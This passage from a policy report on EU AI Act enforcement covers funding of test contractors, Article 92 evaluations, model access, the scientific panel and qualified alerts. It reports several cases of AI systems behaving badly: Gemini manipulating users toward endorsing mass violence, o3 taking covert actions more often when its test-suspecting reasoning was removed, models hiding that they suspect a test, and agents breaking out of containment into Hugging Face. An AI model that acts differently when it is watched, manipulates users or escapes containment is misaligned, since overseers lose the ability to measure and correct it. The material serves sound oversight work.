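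Founders Pledge's best argument for the grants is what FAR.AI had already achieved without a contract. FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval checks whether a model will try to talk someone into a harmful view. According to Founders Pledge, the test showed that Google's Gemini refused direct requests concerning mass violence but would still manipulate users into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed the result, Google developed its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge also says that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework formally tracks manipulation. If so, the Office cannot expect much help on this risk from other companies' own testing.

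Donors can also approve grants in weeks, and Apart's six-month task force would fit almost exactly between the news of the awards and the start of enforcement. If the public budget is too small, the other obvious source of money is the AI industry, whose models the tests are supposed to evaluate.

The arrangement could still cause trouble in a dispute. Suppose the Commission relies on one of these tests to demand that a company mitigate a risk, and the company goes to court. Its lawyers would soon find that the test's funder campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI and, in the same six months, gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and communications in defence of the UK's AI safety policy. This would not make the test wrong, and a second team could answer the objection by repeating the test. But if the test is private to the Commission, few outsiders can do so.

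Donors also influence which risks receive attention. The Commission gave manipulation and sociotechnical risks equal budgets. Founders Pledge then added $700,000 for manipulation and nothing for discrimination or damage to democratic processes. The charity can set its own priorities, but its funding means that the balance between risks in a public enforcement programme depends partly on people who are not accountable to voters or courts.

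Outside money can also hide the full cost of the work. If the Commission pays €1.2 million for results that cost €1.8 million to produce, its officials may budget €1.2 million again in 2028, when the donors may be funding something else. Commercial bidders without a charitable backer will struggle to match the price.

A smaller grant from the same round raises fewer of these problems. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members whose hosts include Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. The coalition has built a common format for recording evaluation results, which CAISI has adopted. The format is public and does not favour any particular finding, and the Office's contractors could save some work by basing their reporting template on it.

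For tests that may be used as evidence, the Commission could reduce the risk by requiring contractors to declare every grant that supports their work, and by publishing the amounts. It could also bar funders from any say over questions and thresholds, and have its own staff rerun a test before relying on it. The chatbot tender already requires bidders to declare conflicts of interest, but an ordinary declaration might not cover a grant from a charity with strong views on AI, so the Commission would have to ask about such grants explicitly.

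## When may outsiders test a model for the Commission?

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a general-purpose model when the provider's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or when the model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. On 20 July 2026 the Commission adopted the implementing regulation that Article 92 calls for. It sets rules for choosing experts and getting access to models, but does not cover the experts' pay.

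There is no public sign that anyone has tested a model under these rules. Mondaq's commentary on the first information requests lists model evaluations among the steps "to be expected". In autumn 2026 the Commission was still gathering information. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) reports that, using questions from the scientific panel, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since.

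### The steps in Article 92

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. These investigations can cover only models in the systemic-risk class, but the Office doesn't have to show first that the Article 91 information is insufficient.

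On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board, but it need not follow the Board's advice, and there is no deadline for an opinion. In an emergency, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures under the implementing regulation before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the law. It does not need a finished evaluation, though officials would still need some technical evidence to make such a finding about a model's dangers.

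Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This can help officials learn what to request. For example, they are unlikely to ask for a version of the model without safeguards if they don't know the company keeps one.

The Commission then requests access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Like a request for information, it must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. Obstructing an evaluation carries the same maximum fine as other breaches by these providers, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Each access request restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, normally up to a total of ten years.

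It is less clear whether the Commission may test a model before its release. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applies to the July incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after an escape, but it would need a broader interpretation of the law to carry out an evaluation meant to prevent one.

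### How the Commission picks its experts

Preparation for the implementing regulation began well before its adoption. In spring 2025, a network of evaluators reviewed one another's assessments of AI models at an AI Office workshop. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission had told EU lawmakers these reviews would inform the rules.

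The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) offers three ways to appoint an expert:

- The Commission can publish a call for expressions of interest, with selection criteria. It may use the applications to set up a standing list and then appoint people from the list without another procedure.
- It can directly appoint members of the scientific panel.
- It can buy the service through one of the procurement procedures in the EU's Financial Regulation.

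A search found no call for expressions of interest under the regulation. Unless the Commission has made unannounced arrangements, panel members are the only experts it could appoint quickly. A procurement as slow as the safety tender would take too long in an urgent case.

The tender's contractors might offer a way around this, because the Commission hired them through an open procurement procedure and their tasks include testing on demand. But it chose them before the regulation existed, so it is uncertain whether that selection also counts for an appointment under Article 92. A provider facing an unwelcome result would have good reason to raise the point.

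Experts must have the relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently and objectively. To assess independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Including earlier appointments is odd, because they tie the expert to the Commission rather than to a provider. It also fits poorly with keeping a standing list of experts, which makes repeat appointments easier.

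The Commission must take these facts into account, but a recent contract with a provider does not automatically exclude anyone. A strict rule would exclude some of the people who know the models best. Apollo Research, for example, a British organisation that tests models for deception, says it works with all the frontier AI companies on evaluations before release. But a lenient rule would give providers an easy argument in court.

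Each expert declares any interests and promises confidentiality, and the Commission checks the expert's security arrangements before the appointment. Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end an appointment if an objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The clause refers to paragraph 4 for these objections instead of paragraph 5, probably because of a drafting error.

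The regulation contains nothing on fees. If the Commission buys the work through procurement, the contract will set the price. For panel members, a recital in the panel's founding regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" when they carry out tasks at the Office's request. The terms for people recruited through a call are unknown, but they will affect who applies. A daily fee may suit a professor who reviews a test plan but not a team that has to build and run the test. At €150,000 a year per specialist, four people working for six weeks would cost about €69,000, excluding computing costs.

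### What a provider has to open up

The Commission specifies the access it wants in a formal decision. It can ask for an API, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Experts may also receive every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The consultation draft also included weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS, and the Commission kept both.

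Access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. An API is enough to compare a model's error rates in Latvian and English, but an investigation into whether a model hides its intentions could justify asking for much more access.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds and volumes, because a slow connection can ruin a test even if nobody formally refuses access. For example, a team might want to run an agent 500 times, with each run using two million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). If the provider caps traffic at 100,000 tokens a minute, the test takes almost a week, running continuously. If the team then finds a mistake in its software and has to start over, it needs another week.

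Providers may have to switch off logging that would record the Commission's work, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This protects the private test questions described earlier. But logs also help a provider notice theft or misuse, so without them it has to rely more on the experts' own security.

A provider cannot keep the results from the Commission, but it has a right to see evidence used against it. If the Commission sends preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, the provider receives the documents cited in them, with confidential passages removed. Named lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can see the full file under strict conditions. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes.

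Under those rules, the tests may not stay secret. The right of access does not cover the Commission's internal documents, which may include its test questions. But if a fine depended on the answers to those questions, judges might want the company's experts to check them.

### Contractors, appointed experts and external evaluators

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) also asks providers of models with systemic risk to have independent external evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. The provider engages these evaluators and normally pays them. They do not act for the Commission, although the Office relies on their work when it judges whether a provider has met its duties.

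According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that has signed the Code can avoid external evaluation only if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. Samwald and colleagues give a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A provider that finds no suitable evaluator must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

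This is close to what interface, a Berlin think tank, recommended during the drafting. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an assessor failed. The exemption for similarly safe models is wider than interface proposed, and it may matter more in practice because companies often release a series of closely related models.

| | Contractor | Appointed expert | External evaluator |
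|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Builds tests for the AI Office and runs some on request | Tests a particular model for the Commission | Tests a provider's model under the Code |
| Who pays | The Commission, with donors covering some related work | Presumably the Commission, on terms not yet public | Normally the provider |
| Who chooses | The Commission, by tender | The Commission, through a call, the panel or procurement | The provider |
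| Access to the model | Public access, or whatever the Commission arranges | Set by a formal decision, up to weights and employee-level access | Granted by the provider, which should make it adequate under the Code |
| Who sees the results | The Commission | The Commission, and the provider if they support findings against it | The provider, and the AI Office through the provider's report on the model |

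One organisation could hold all three roles at different times. FAR.AI, for instance, is already a contractor, could apply to become an appointed expert and could test a model for its developer. To judge how independent a test was, a reader therefore needs to know who commissioned it and what access the testers had, as well as who ran it.

### The workshop on qualifications and independence

The Code does not fully settle who counts as qualified and independent, and the AI Office has begun to narrow the question. On 12 June 2026, the Office invited specialists to a workshop on requirements for external evaluators and gave them nine days to apply (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Applicants needed experience with high-quality evaluations of systemic risks, a record of influential writing on the subject, or both.

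The Office expressly excluded the panel, and the experts it may appoint under Article 92, from the discussion. They fall under separate rules, so an organisation could qualify to test a model for its provider but not for the Commission.

The Office selected 20 organisations for the online workshop on 15 July, and experts from 19 took part. The Office presented a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission published this document with a workshop report on 21 October. Evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the skills to test it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

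Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and some suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence. Financial independence is bound to be difficult while the company under test pays the evaluator. A scoring system could account for how much of an evaluator's income comes from one provider, or whether payment depends on the result, but the evaluator would still be paid by the company it tests.

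The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change. It also wrote of communicating "(parts of)" the scoring system, so some criteria may stay internal. A low score by itself would probably not put a provider in breach of the Act, but it would give the Office a reason to trust the evaluator's results less. The scoring system falls short of the accreditation scheme that interface had called for, in which evaluators would know in advance whether they qualified.

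### What testers cannot learn by asking questions

With query access, testers send a model inputs and read its answers, much as a customer does. A single success, such as a working attack on a computer network, can prove that a model is able to do something. Showing that it cannot is much harder. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3 percent. The failures don't show whether the model lacked the ability, a filter stopped it or it held back.

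Models may hold back because they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, uses the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. Some models mention their suspicion in their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning they write before answering, and testers who can read it may notice.

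Apollo and OpenAI went further by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, which query access alone would not have allowed. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The two comparisons started from very different rates, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Still, a tester who saw only the 13.2 percent rate would have estimated the problem at little more than half the rate found after the passages were removed.

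Reading the chain of thought is not always enough either. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations, the internal values the model computes while producing an answer, and found signs of unstated evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for stated awareness. Researchers infer unstated awareness from patterns in these values, so the 6.5 percent is an estimate, and outsiders without the same access cannot check it.

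Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to receive the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and fine-tuning access, so that they can train the model further. If a company can make its model less aware that it is being tested, outside evaluators should have an equivalent tool. Outsiders should normally get any type of access that the company's own tests relied on.

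Apollo tests models for these companies and would benefit from better access, but the experiments support its case for tests of deception and loss of control. The case is weaker for the railway help page described earlier, where a model is unlikely to behave differently in a test.

The Code does not settle the dispute. Apollo reads the Code's list of "adequate access", which includes chains of thought and activations where appropriate, as applying to a provider's in-house evaluators. It suggests that guidelines should spell out what outsiders must get. Appointed experts have a much stronger position, because the implementing regulation already allows nearly everything on Apollo's list.

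Providers have serious reasons to limit access. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, and each person or computer with access to them increases the risk of theft. Competitors could use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, and a version without safeguards could be dangerous if misused. Outside testing also takes up engineers' time and computing power. During the drafting of the Code, industry objected that the proposed demands went well beyond existing practice.

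Apollo proposes doing the most sensitive work in protected, isolated environments. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. After July 2026, developers can hardly claim that their own environments are a safe alternative, though they may reasonably ask whether a public administration can contain a model that its developer could not.

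Testers may also need to talk to the people who built the model. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be more careful about what they tell testers.

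The AI Office is considering embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work with a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This would give outsiders much of the access that employees have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announced an online workshop on the subject for January 2027. The Office asked who should grade the evaluators, whether they should see training data and incident records, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact their reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to embed outside evaluators, but nobody has settled who will pay them or to whom they will report.

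Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that Hungary has proposed going further, with EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams would answer to public authorities, whereas an embedded evaluator works under an agreement with the company.

Martino Lena doubts that access alone is enough. Companies also decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. The taxonomy would cost far less than embedding people and would help evaluators ask better questions. But a company could describe its choices selectively, so someone with access would still have to compare the description with what its staff actually did.

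## Who sits on the scientific panel, and how were they chosen?

The Commission chose the scientific panel's 60 members from hundreds of applicants and appointed them on 1 June 2026. Most work at universities, and some come from organisations that test AI models or study AI policy. The Commission applied national quotas, which critics worried would keep out better-qualified people.

### What the panel is for

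Most of the panel's tasks under Article 68 of the AI Act concern general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members advise the AI Office, issue qualified alerts, help the Office develop benchmarks, and contribute to its tools and templates.

National market surveillance authorities, which check AI products, can also ask the panel for support, including in cross-border investigations. The panel also assists the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, through which the Commission settles disputes about one country's measures against an AI system.

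The first members may not suit all of this work equally well. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) sought expertise on general-purpose models and systems because the rules on them were taking effect. A national authority with a question about hospital software may therefore find few members who know the field. The Commission can correct this in 2028, since it sets new criteria in each call.

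### The rules for filling 60 seats

The selection rules come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), adopted on 7 March 2025 after a committee of Member State representatives had given its opinion. The panel may have no more than 60 members, and the Commission used the full number after consulting the AI Board. The Commission may renew members' two-year terms. It had to follow these rules in choosing the first members:

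- Each EU country should have at least one and at most three nationals on the panel. The same applies to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA).
- Nationals of those 30 countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. With 60 members, that means 48 seats, leaving at most 12 for everyone else.
- If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.
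- Members must be independent of AI providers. They cannot work for one, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

The panel must include at least one expert from a country only if a qualified person from that country applies and the panel can still cover the relevant fields of expertise.

*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission press release that opened the call, describes the four-fifths rule more loosely, as covering the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Switzerland belongs to EFTA but not to the EEA, so under the regulation a Swiss member takes one of the 12 remaining seats.

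Members serve in a personal capacity and cannot send a colleague in their place. Under *Article 68*(4), they may not seek or take instructions from anyone. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, congratulated ten affiliated members and listed each as "representing" a country, although members do not legally represent anyone.

### From the call to the appointments

The call ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and had to show that their research had influenced the study of AI or its effects. They also had to prove expertise in at least one of eight fields:

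- evaluating models, including red-teaming, uplift studies and forecasts of what AI will be able to do
- identifying, modelling and estimating risks
- technical safeguards and companies' procedures for managing risk
- misuse and its effects on society, from biological weapons to manipulation and discrimination
- cyber offence
- providers' own security, including protection against theft of a model's weights
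- risks that emerge from a model's tendencies and abilities, such as deception or copying itself
- measuring the computing power used in training

Applicants needed expertise in only one listed field, so a specialist in biological weapons could qualify without knowing how to count floating-point operations. This suits a body that divides its work among small teams. The list has also remained relevant. It already included containment failures and recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves or building better successors), and both were on the agenda of the panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026.

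Each application included a statement of motivation, a curriculum vitae and a declaration of interests. Candidates could add a statement from a public authority in their country vouching for their expertise, but the Commission made the choice.

The Commission has apparently not published the number of applications. The only available figure, "hundreds", comes from Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament. He used it in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) to argue that officials had a strong pool to choose from. If there were 300 applicants, one in five got a seat.

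The selection took 260 days from the deadline to the announcement, about 100 days longer than the AI safety tender took to reach its first award news, so the Office had no panel to consult during the first ten months that providers' duties applied. Qualified applicants who were not selected went onto a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace members who leave.

### The 60 members

The European Commission publishes every member's name and nationality. Counted by country, the panel looks like this:

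| Group | Countries | Members |
|---|---|---|
| EU, three members each | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| EU, two members each | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| EU, one member each | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 14 |
| EEA, outside the EU | Iceland, Norway | 2 |
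| Other countries | Canada, United Kingdom, United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

Of the panel's 60 members, 49 are from the EU and EEA, one more than the minimum. Judging by first names, about two-fifths of the 60 are women.

The best-known member is probably Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He helped write the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which Matthias Samwald, another panel member, co-led, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026). Both can explain what the drafters meant by a vague clause, but they may be slower than others to conclude that the clause was a mistake.

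Several members run organisations that test or audit AI. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, the lead contractor for Lot 1. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the auditing institute AVERI. Others work in public research or civil society.

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair. They nominated Nicolas Moës, a Belgian who runs the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, as vice-chair, according to El Cronista's *UN*. The regulation lets the panel recommend both by simple majority, but the Commission formally appoints them.

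Ó hÉigeartaigh's research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, is unusually well represented. The University of Cambridge names two current colleagues on the panel, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, and two former members of the centre, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. Including Ó hÉigeartaigh, the five all have different nationalities, so the national limits did not prevent this concentration. People who have worked in the same place can disagree, but they are more likely to share assumptions about which risks matter.

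### Did the quotas keep out better experts?

Zenner argued against the quotas in October 2025, while the Commission was still choosing the panel's members. He was an adviser to Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, but was writing in a personal capacity. He argued that Member States could press the Commission to include national quotas because they had to approve the implementing regulation. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert prepared for the most advanced AI.

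He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions in the regulation to leave a country without a seat if its candidates were not good enough. He also wanted independent evaluators who had themselves found dangerous abilities in models, and members in their 20s and 30s who could do the detailed work. He thought earlier EU expert groups had relied too heavily on generalists who knew public administration better than the technology.

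The published list allows a partial test of his fears. All 27 EU countries have a member on the panel, and Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 inhabitants, is the only EEA country without one.

The minimum of one member per country can have decided at most 16 seats, those of the 14 EU countries with a single member and of Iceland and Norway. Elsewhere in the EU, the Commission chose more people than the minimum required. Ó hÉigeartaigh holds the Irish seat, one of the 16, and the panel later chose him as chair, so it is unlikely that he was an unqualified candidate picked only to meet the quota.

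The other 15 are more mixed, judging by two examples. Denmark's Dan Saattrup Smart created EuroEval, a benchmark that compares language models across European languages, so his experience is close to what Zenner asked for. Slovenia's Emilija Stojmenova Duh is an engineer and a former minister for digital transformation. She probably knows more than most members about how national authorities work, but her background is closer to the public-service profile that Zenner criticised.

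The upper limits may have excluded more strong candidates than the minimum did. Seven EU countries have reached their maximum of three members, so a fourth German or French candidate could not be appointed, however strong. Countries outside the EEA, including the United States and the United Kingdom, where many of the leading AI safety organisations are based, could together fill at most 12 seats and received 11. The unused twelfth seat suggests that this limit had little effect, unless officials kept a margin in case a European member left.

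The panel includes evaluators, as Zenner wanted, among them Gleave and Hobbhahn. It is unclear whether it also includes the younger members he wanted, because the list gives no ages. A full test would compare the people appointed with those on the reserve list, but the Commission's page about the panel does not name the reserves.

There are also good reasons for spreading the seats across countries. The regulation presents the minimum as a matter of fair representation. The panel is also meant to strengthen national authorities, which is easier for an expert who speaks a country's language and knows its administration. Models may perform worse in less widely spoken languages, and researchers from the countries concerned are more likely to notice. A costly decision against a large company will also be easier to defend to 27 governments if the experts who advised on it did not all come from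 three or four countries.

The quotas serve these aims imperfectly because they are based on nationality, not place of work. At least four EU nationals on the panel work at Oxford or Cambridge. Maksym Andriushchenko, a Ukrainian, and Sahar Abdelnabi, an Egyptian, work in Tübingen, Germany, but count as non-EEA members. This flexibility helped the Commission find strong candidates under the quotas, but it also means that an Italian member who lives in Oxford may be of little help to Italy's own authority.

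The quotas seem to have done less damage than Zenner feared. A few weaker members would do little harm to most of the panel's written advice, because small teams prepare it. They would matter more in votes, where every member's vote counts equally.

### How the panel does its work

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the panel's secretariat. The secretariat identifies and manages conflicts of interest, monitors whether members follow the rules of procedure, and handles requests from national authorities.

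For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. It consults the chair first and considers each member's expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest. Members can say whether they are interested. If the Commission also wants a member to test a model under Article 92, it must check whether this would compromise the member's current panel work and, if so, reassign the panel work to someone else.

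The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. It reimburses travel but pays members no fee for ordinary meetings or for commenting on a colleague's draft. If five subjects each had a separate team of three, 15 of the 60 members would have paid work and the other 45 would not. In its call, the Commission still asks all members to attend regularly, prepare for meetings and comment on documents.

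Members may also start work on their own initiative, including a qualified alert. But they are paid only for work the AI Office requests, so anyone who wants to investigate a neglected risk may have to do it in their spare time. Most members have full-time jobs, so the Office will strongly influence what the panel studies. It invited members to suggest future topics at a meeting on 23 November 2026, which gives them a chance to be paid for working on their own ideas.

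A rapporteur who needs a company's documents can ask the Commission to request them, but only with the support of a third of the panel (20 members). The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether the information is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the company hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them, so up to 57 members must judge the team's conclusions without seeing the documents.

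If a rapporteur reports that a company's hacking tests were too weak, the other members can question the reasoning and ask what kind of test the company ran, but they can't check its logs. This protects trade secrets, but it makes the choice of the three people who can check them very important. If at least three members ask, the chair may also have the secretariat organise a public hearing to gather evidence from companies, researchers or other interested groups.

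All members sign a declaration of confidentiality, so a professor who reads a provider's unpublished results for the panel can't use them in an academic paper. Members can lose their seats for breaching confidentiality or failing to meet the rules on independence.

The Commission has considerable influence over a panel that is supposed to advise it independently. It appoints the members, assigns their tasks, helps run their secretariat and decides whether they may see company documents. Members are protected mainly by the ban on giving them instructions, their freedom to start work without a request and the duty to publish their advice, but they still have less control over what they examine than over what they say.

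### Requests from national authorities

A market surveillance authority may not know whether a fault in an AI product comes from the product itself or from the general-purpose model inside it. If it wants the panel's help, it must explain to the AI Office what it needs and why. The Office considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, how much time the panel has, and whether all Member States can access the panel's experts.

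The Office must decide within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and it can ask for more information before deciding. If it accepts, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors. If it refuses, it must give its reasons. The regulation sets no deadline for the advice itself, so a national authority with an urgent case cannot count on an answer within weeks.

Payment for this work is also unclear. Article 69 of the AI Act allows the EU to charge Member States for experts' help, but the regulation on the panel sets no fee. Its clause on pay covers tasks requested by the AI Office but does not expressly include those that begin with a national authority. A high fee would be hardest on small countries, which have the fewest specialists of their own.

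### What the panel has published

The secretariat must publish members' names, CVs and declarations, the rules of procedure, and the conclusions of any hearings. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception could cover a good deal of advice about foreign AI companies.

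The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has the list of members, their biographies and declarations of interests, and the declarations of confidentiality and commitment. It lists no opinions, recommendations, minutes or formal subgroups, and does not mention the rules of procedure. These may exist elsewhere, but a search up to the end of November found no published opinion.

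So far, the panel is known only to have contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell which questions came from the panel, or whether the Office left out any that the panel proposed.

The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, the European Commission reported two days later. Almost a quarter of the members' two-year term had passed by then, and they were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on the five types of risk in the AI safety tender.

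Because of this overlap, the panel could review the contractors' risk models and thresholds before the Office relies on them. That would partly make up for the secrecy of the tests, provided the reviewers have no ties to the contractors.

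## How does a qualified alert work, and what can it achieve?

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model. A majority of the panel's members must approve it, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can use all its powers without one. A search up to early December 2026 found no sign that the panel had issued an alert, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

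### The two grounds

The text on the European Commission's *Article 90* page allows an alert where the panel has "reason to suspect" one of two things:

- that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level"
- that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk class

"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than the "serious and substantiated concern" the Commission needs before it can ask for mitigation. The panel has no laboratory and no right to test models on its own, so a stricter standard would have made alerts nearly impossible.

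The risk must still be "concrete" and "identifiable", so a warning that models in general are getting better at hacking would not qualify. The panel would have to name a model, explain how it could cause harm and show why the harm would matter at EU level.

The second ground concerns classification, and it is most useful when a provider hasn't disclosed details of its model, such as how much computing it used in training. For example, a panel member might estimate from press reports that a company trained a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days, with each chip performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That comes to roughly 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations, twice the threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. Even if the true figure were half as high, the model would be at about the threshold, so the panel would have reason to suspect that it belongs in the systemic-risk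 class.

For a model below the threshold, the panel would have to argue that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users.

### Drafting the alert and voting on it

Members preparing an alert on their own initiative can gather evidence at a public hearing. The published conclusions would also show outsiders what the panel was looking into.

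Under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. Because the majority is of members, not votes cast, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If ten members stood aside because of a conflict of interest, 31 of the other 50, or 62 percent, would still have to vote in favour.

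The rules of procedure could make this easier. Under the regulation, they are expected to cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If that method applied to alerts, members who didn't answer would in effect count as supporters. It is unclear whether it does apply, or whether it would satisfy the majority rule. The panel can adopt its rules only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, so it has a say in the voting procedure for the alerts it receives.

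The alert can be short. It must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information that members have gathered themselves. It does not have to include a test result. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can later correct, change or withdraw it, which is useful while the facts about an incident are still coming out.

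### How the panel can get evidence from a provider

Public information may not be enough to persuade 31 experts. *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, therefore calls for a mechanism through which the panel can have the Commission demand documents from a provider.

The rapporteur's request for documents from a provider needs the support of a third of the panel's members and the Office's approval. The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do the task without the documents and that the request is limited to what the task requires. The Office must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees and the provider answers, the rapporteur must promise to use the documents only for the stated purpose and describe how the team will keep them confidential. Access is limited in time and may be refused if the Office foresees a security or confidentiality problem.

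The Office can therefore refuse a request at two points, before it asks the company for documents and after they arrive. It must regularly tell the AI Board about the requests it has received and its decisions, so national governments would at least notice a pattern of refusals.

Only a rapporteur may request documents, and officials, not the panel, appoint rapporteurs. One article of the regulation gives that job to the Commission and another gives it to the secretariat. On a strict reading, members who want to investigate something the Office would prefer to leave alone need officials to appoint them before they can request documents.

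Even if the request succeeds and the three members who may read the answers all support an alert, they still have to persuade 28 colleagues who have not seen the evidence. Strong public evidence may therefore help an alert more than confidential documents.

### What can follow an alert

The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93, which cover information requests, evaluations and requests that a provider change something. If it needs more information, it can ask the panel, and the two weeks begin only when the panel has answered. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask. If the Office decides against measures, it closes the alert.

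The Office must inform the AI Board before launching a measure. After consulting the chair, the secretariat then appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure. The panel therefore has a guaranteed advisory role when an alert leads to action, but the Commission makes the decision.

| Possible next step | What the Commission needs first | What the provider has to do |
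|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated purpose and legal basis | Hand over documents or answer questions |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board and, for a compliance check, insufficient information from the provider | Give access to the model |
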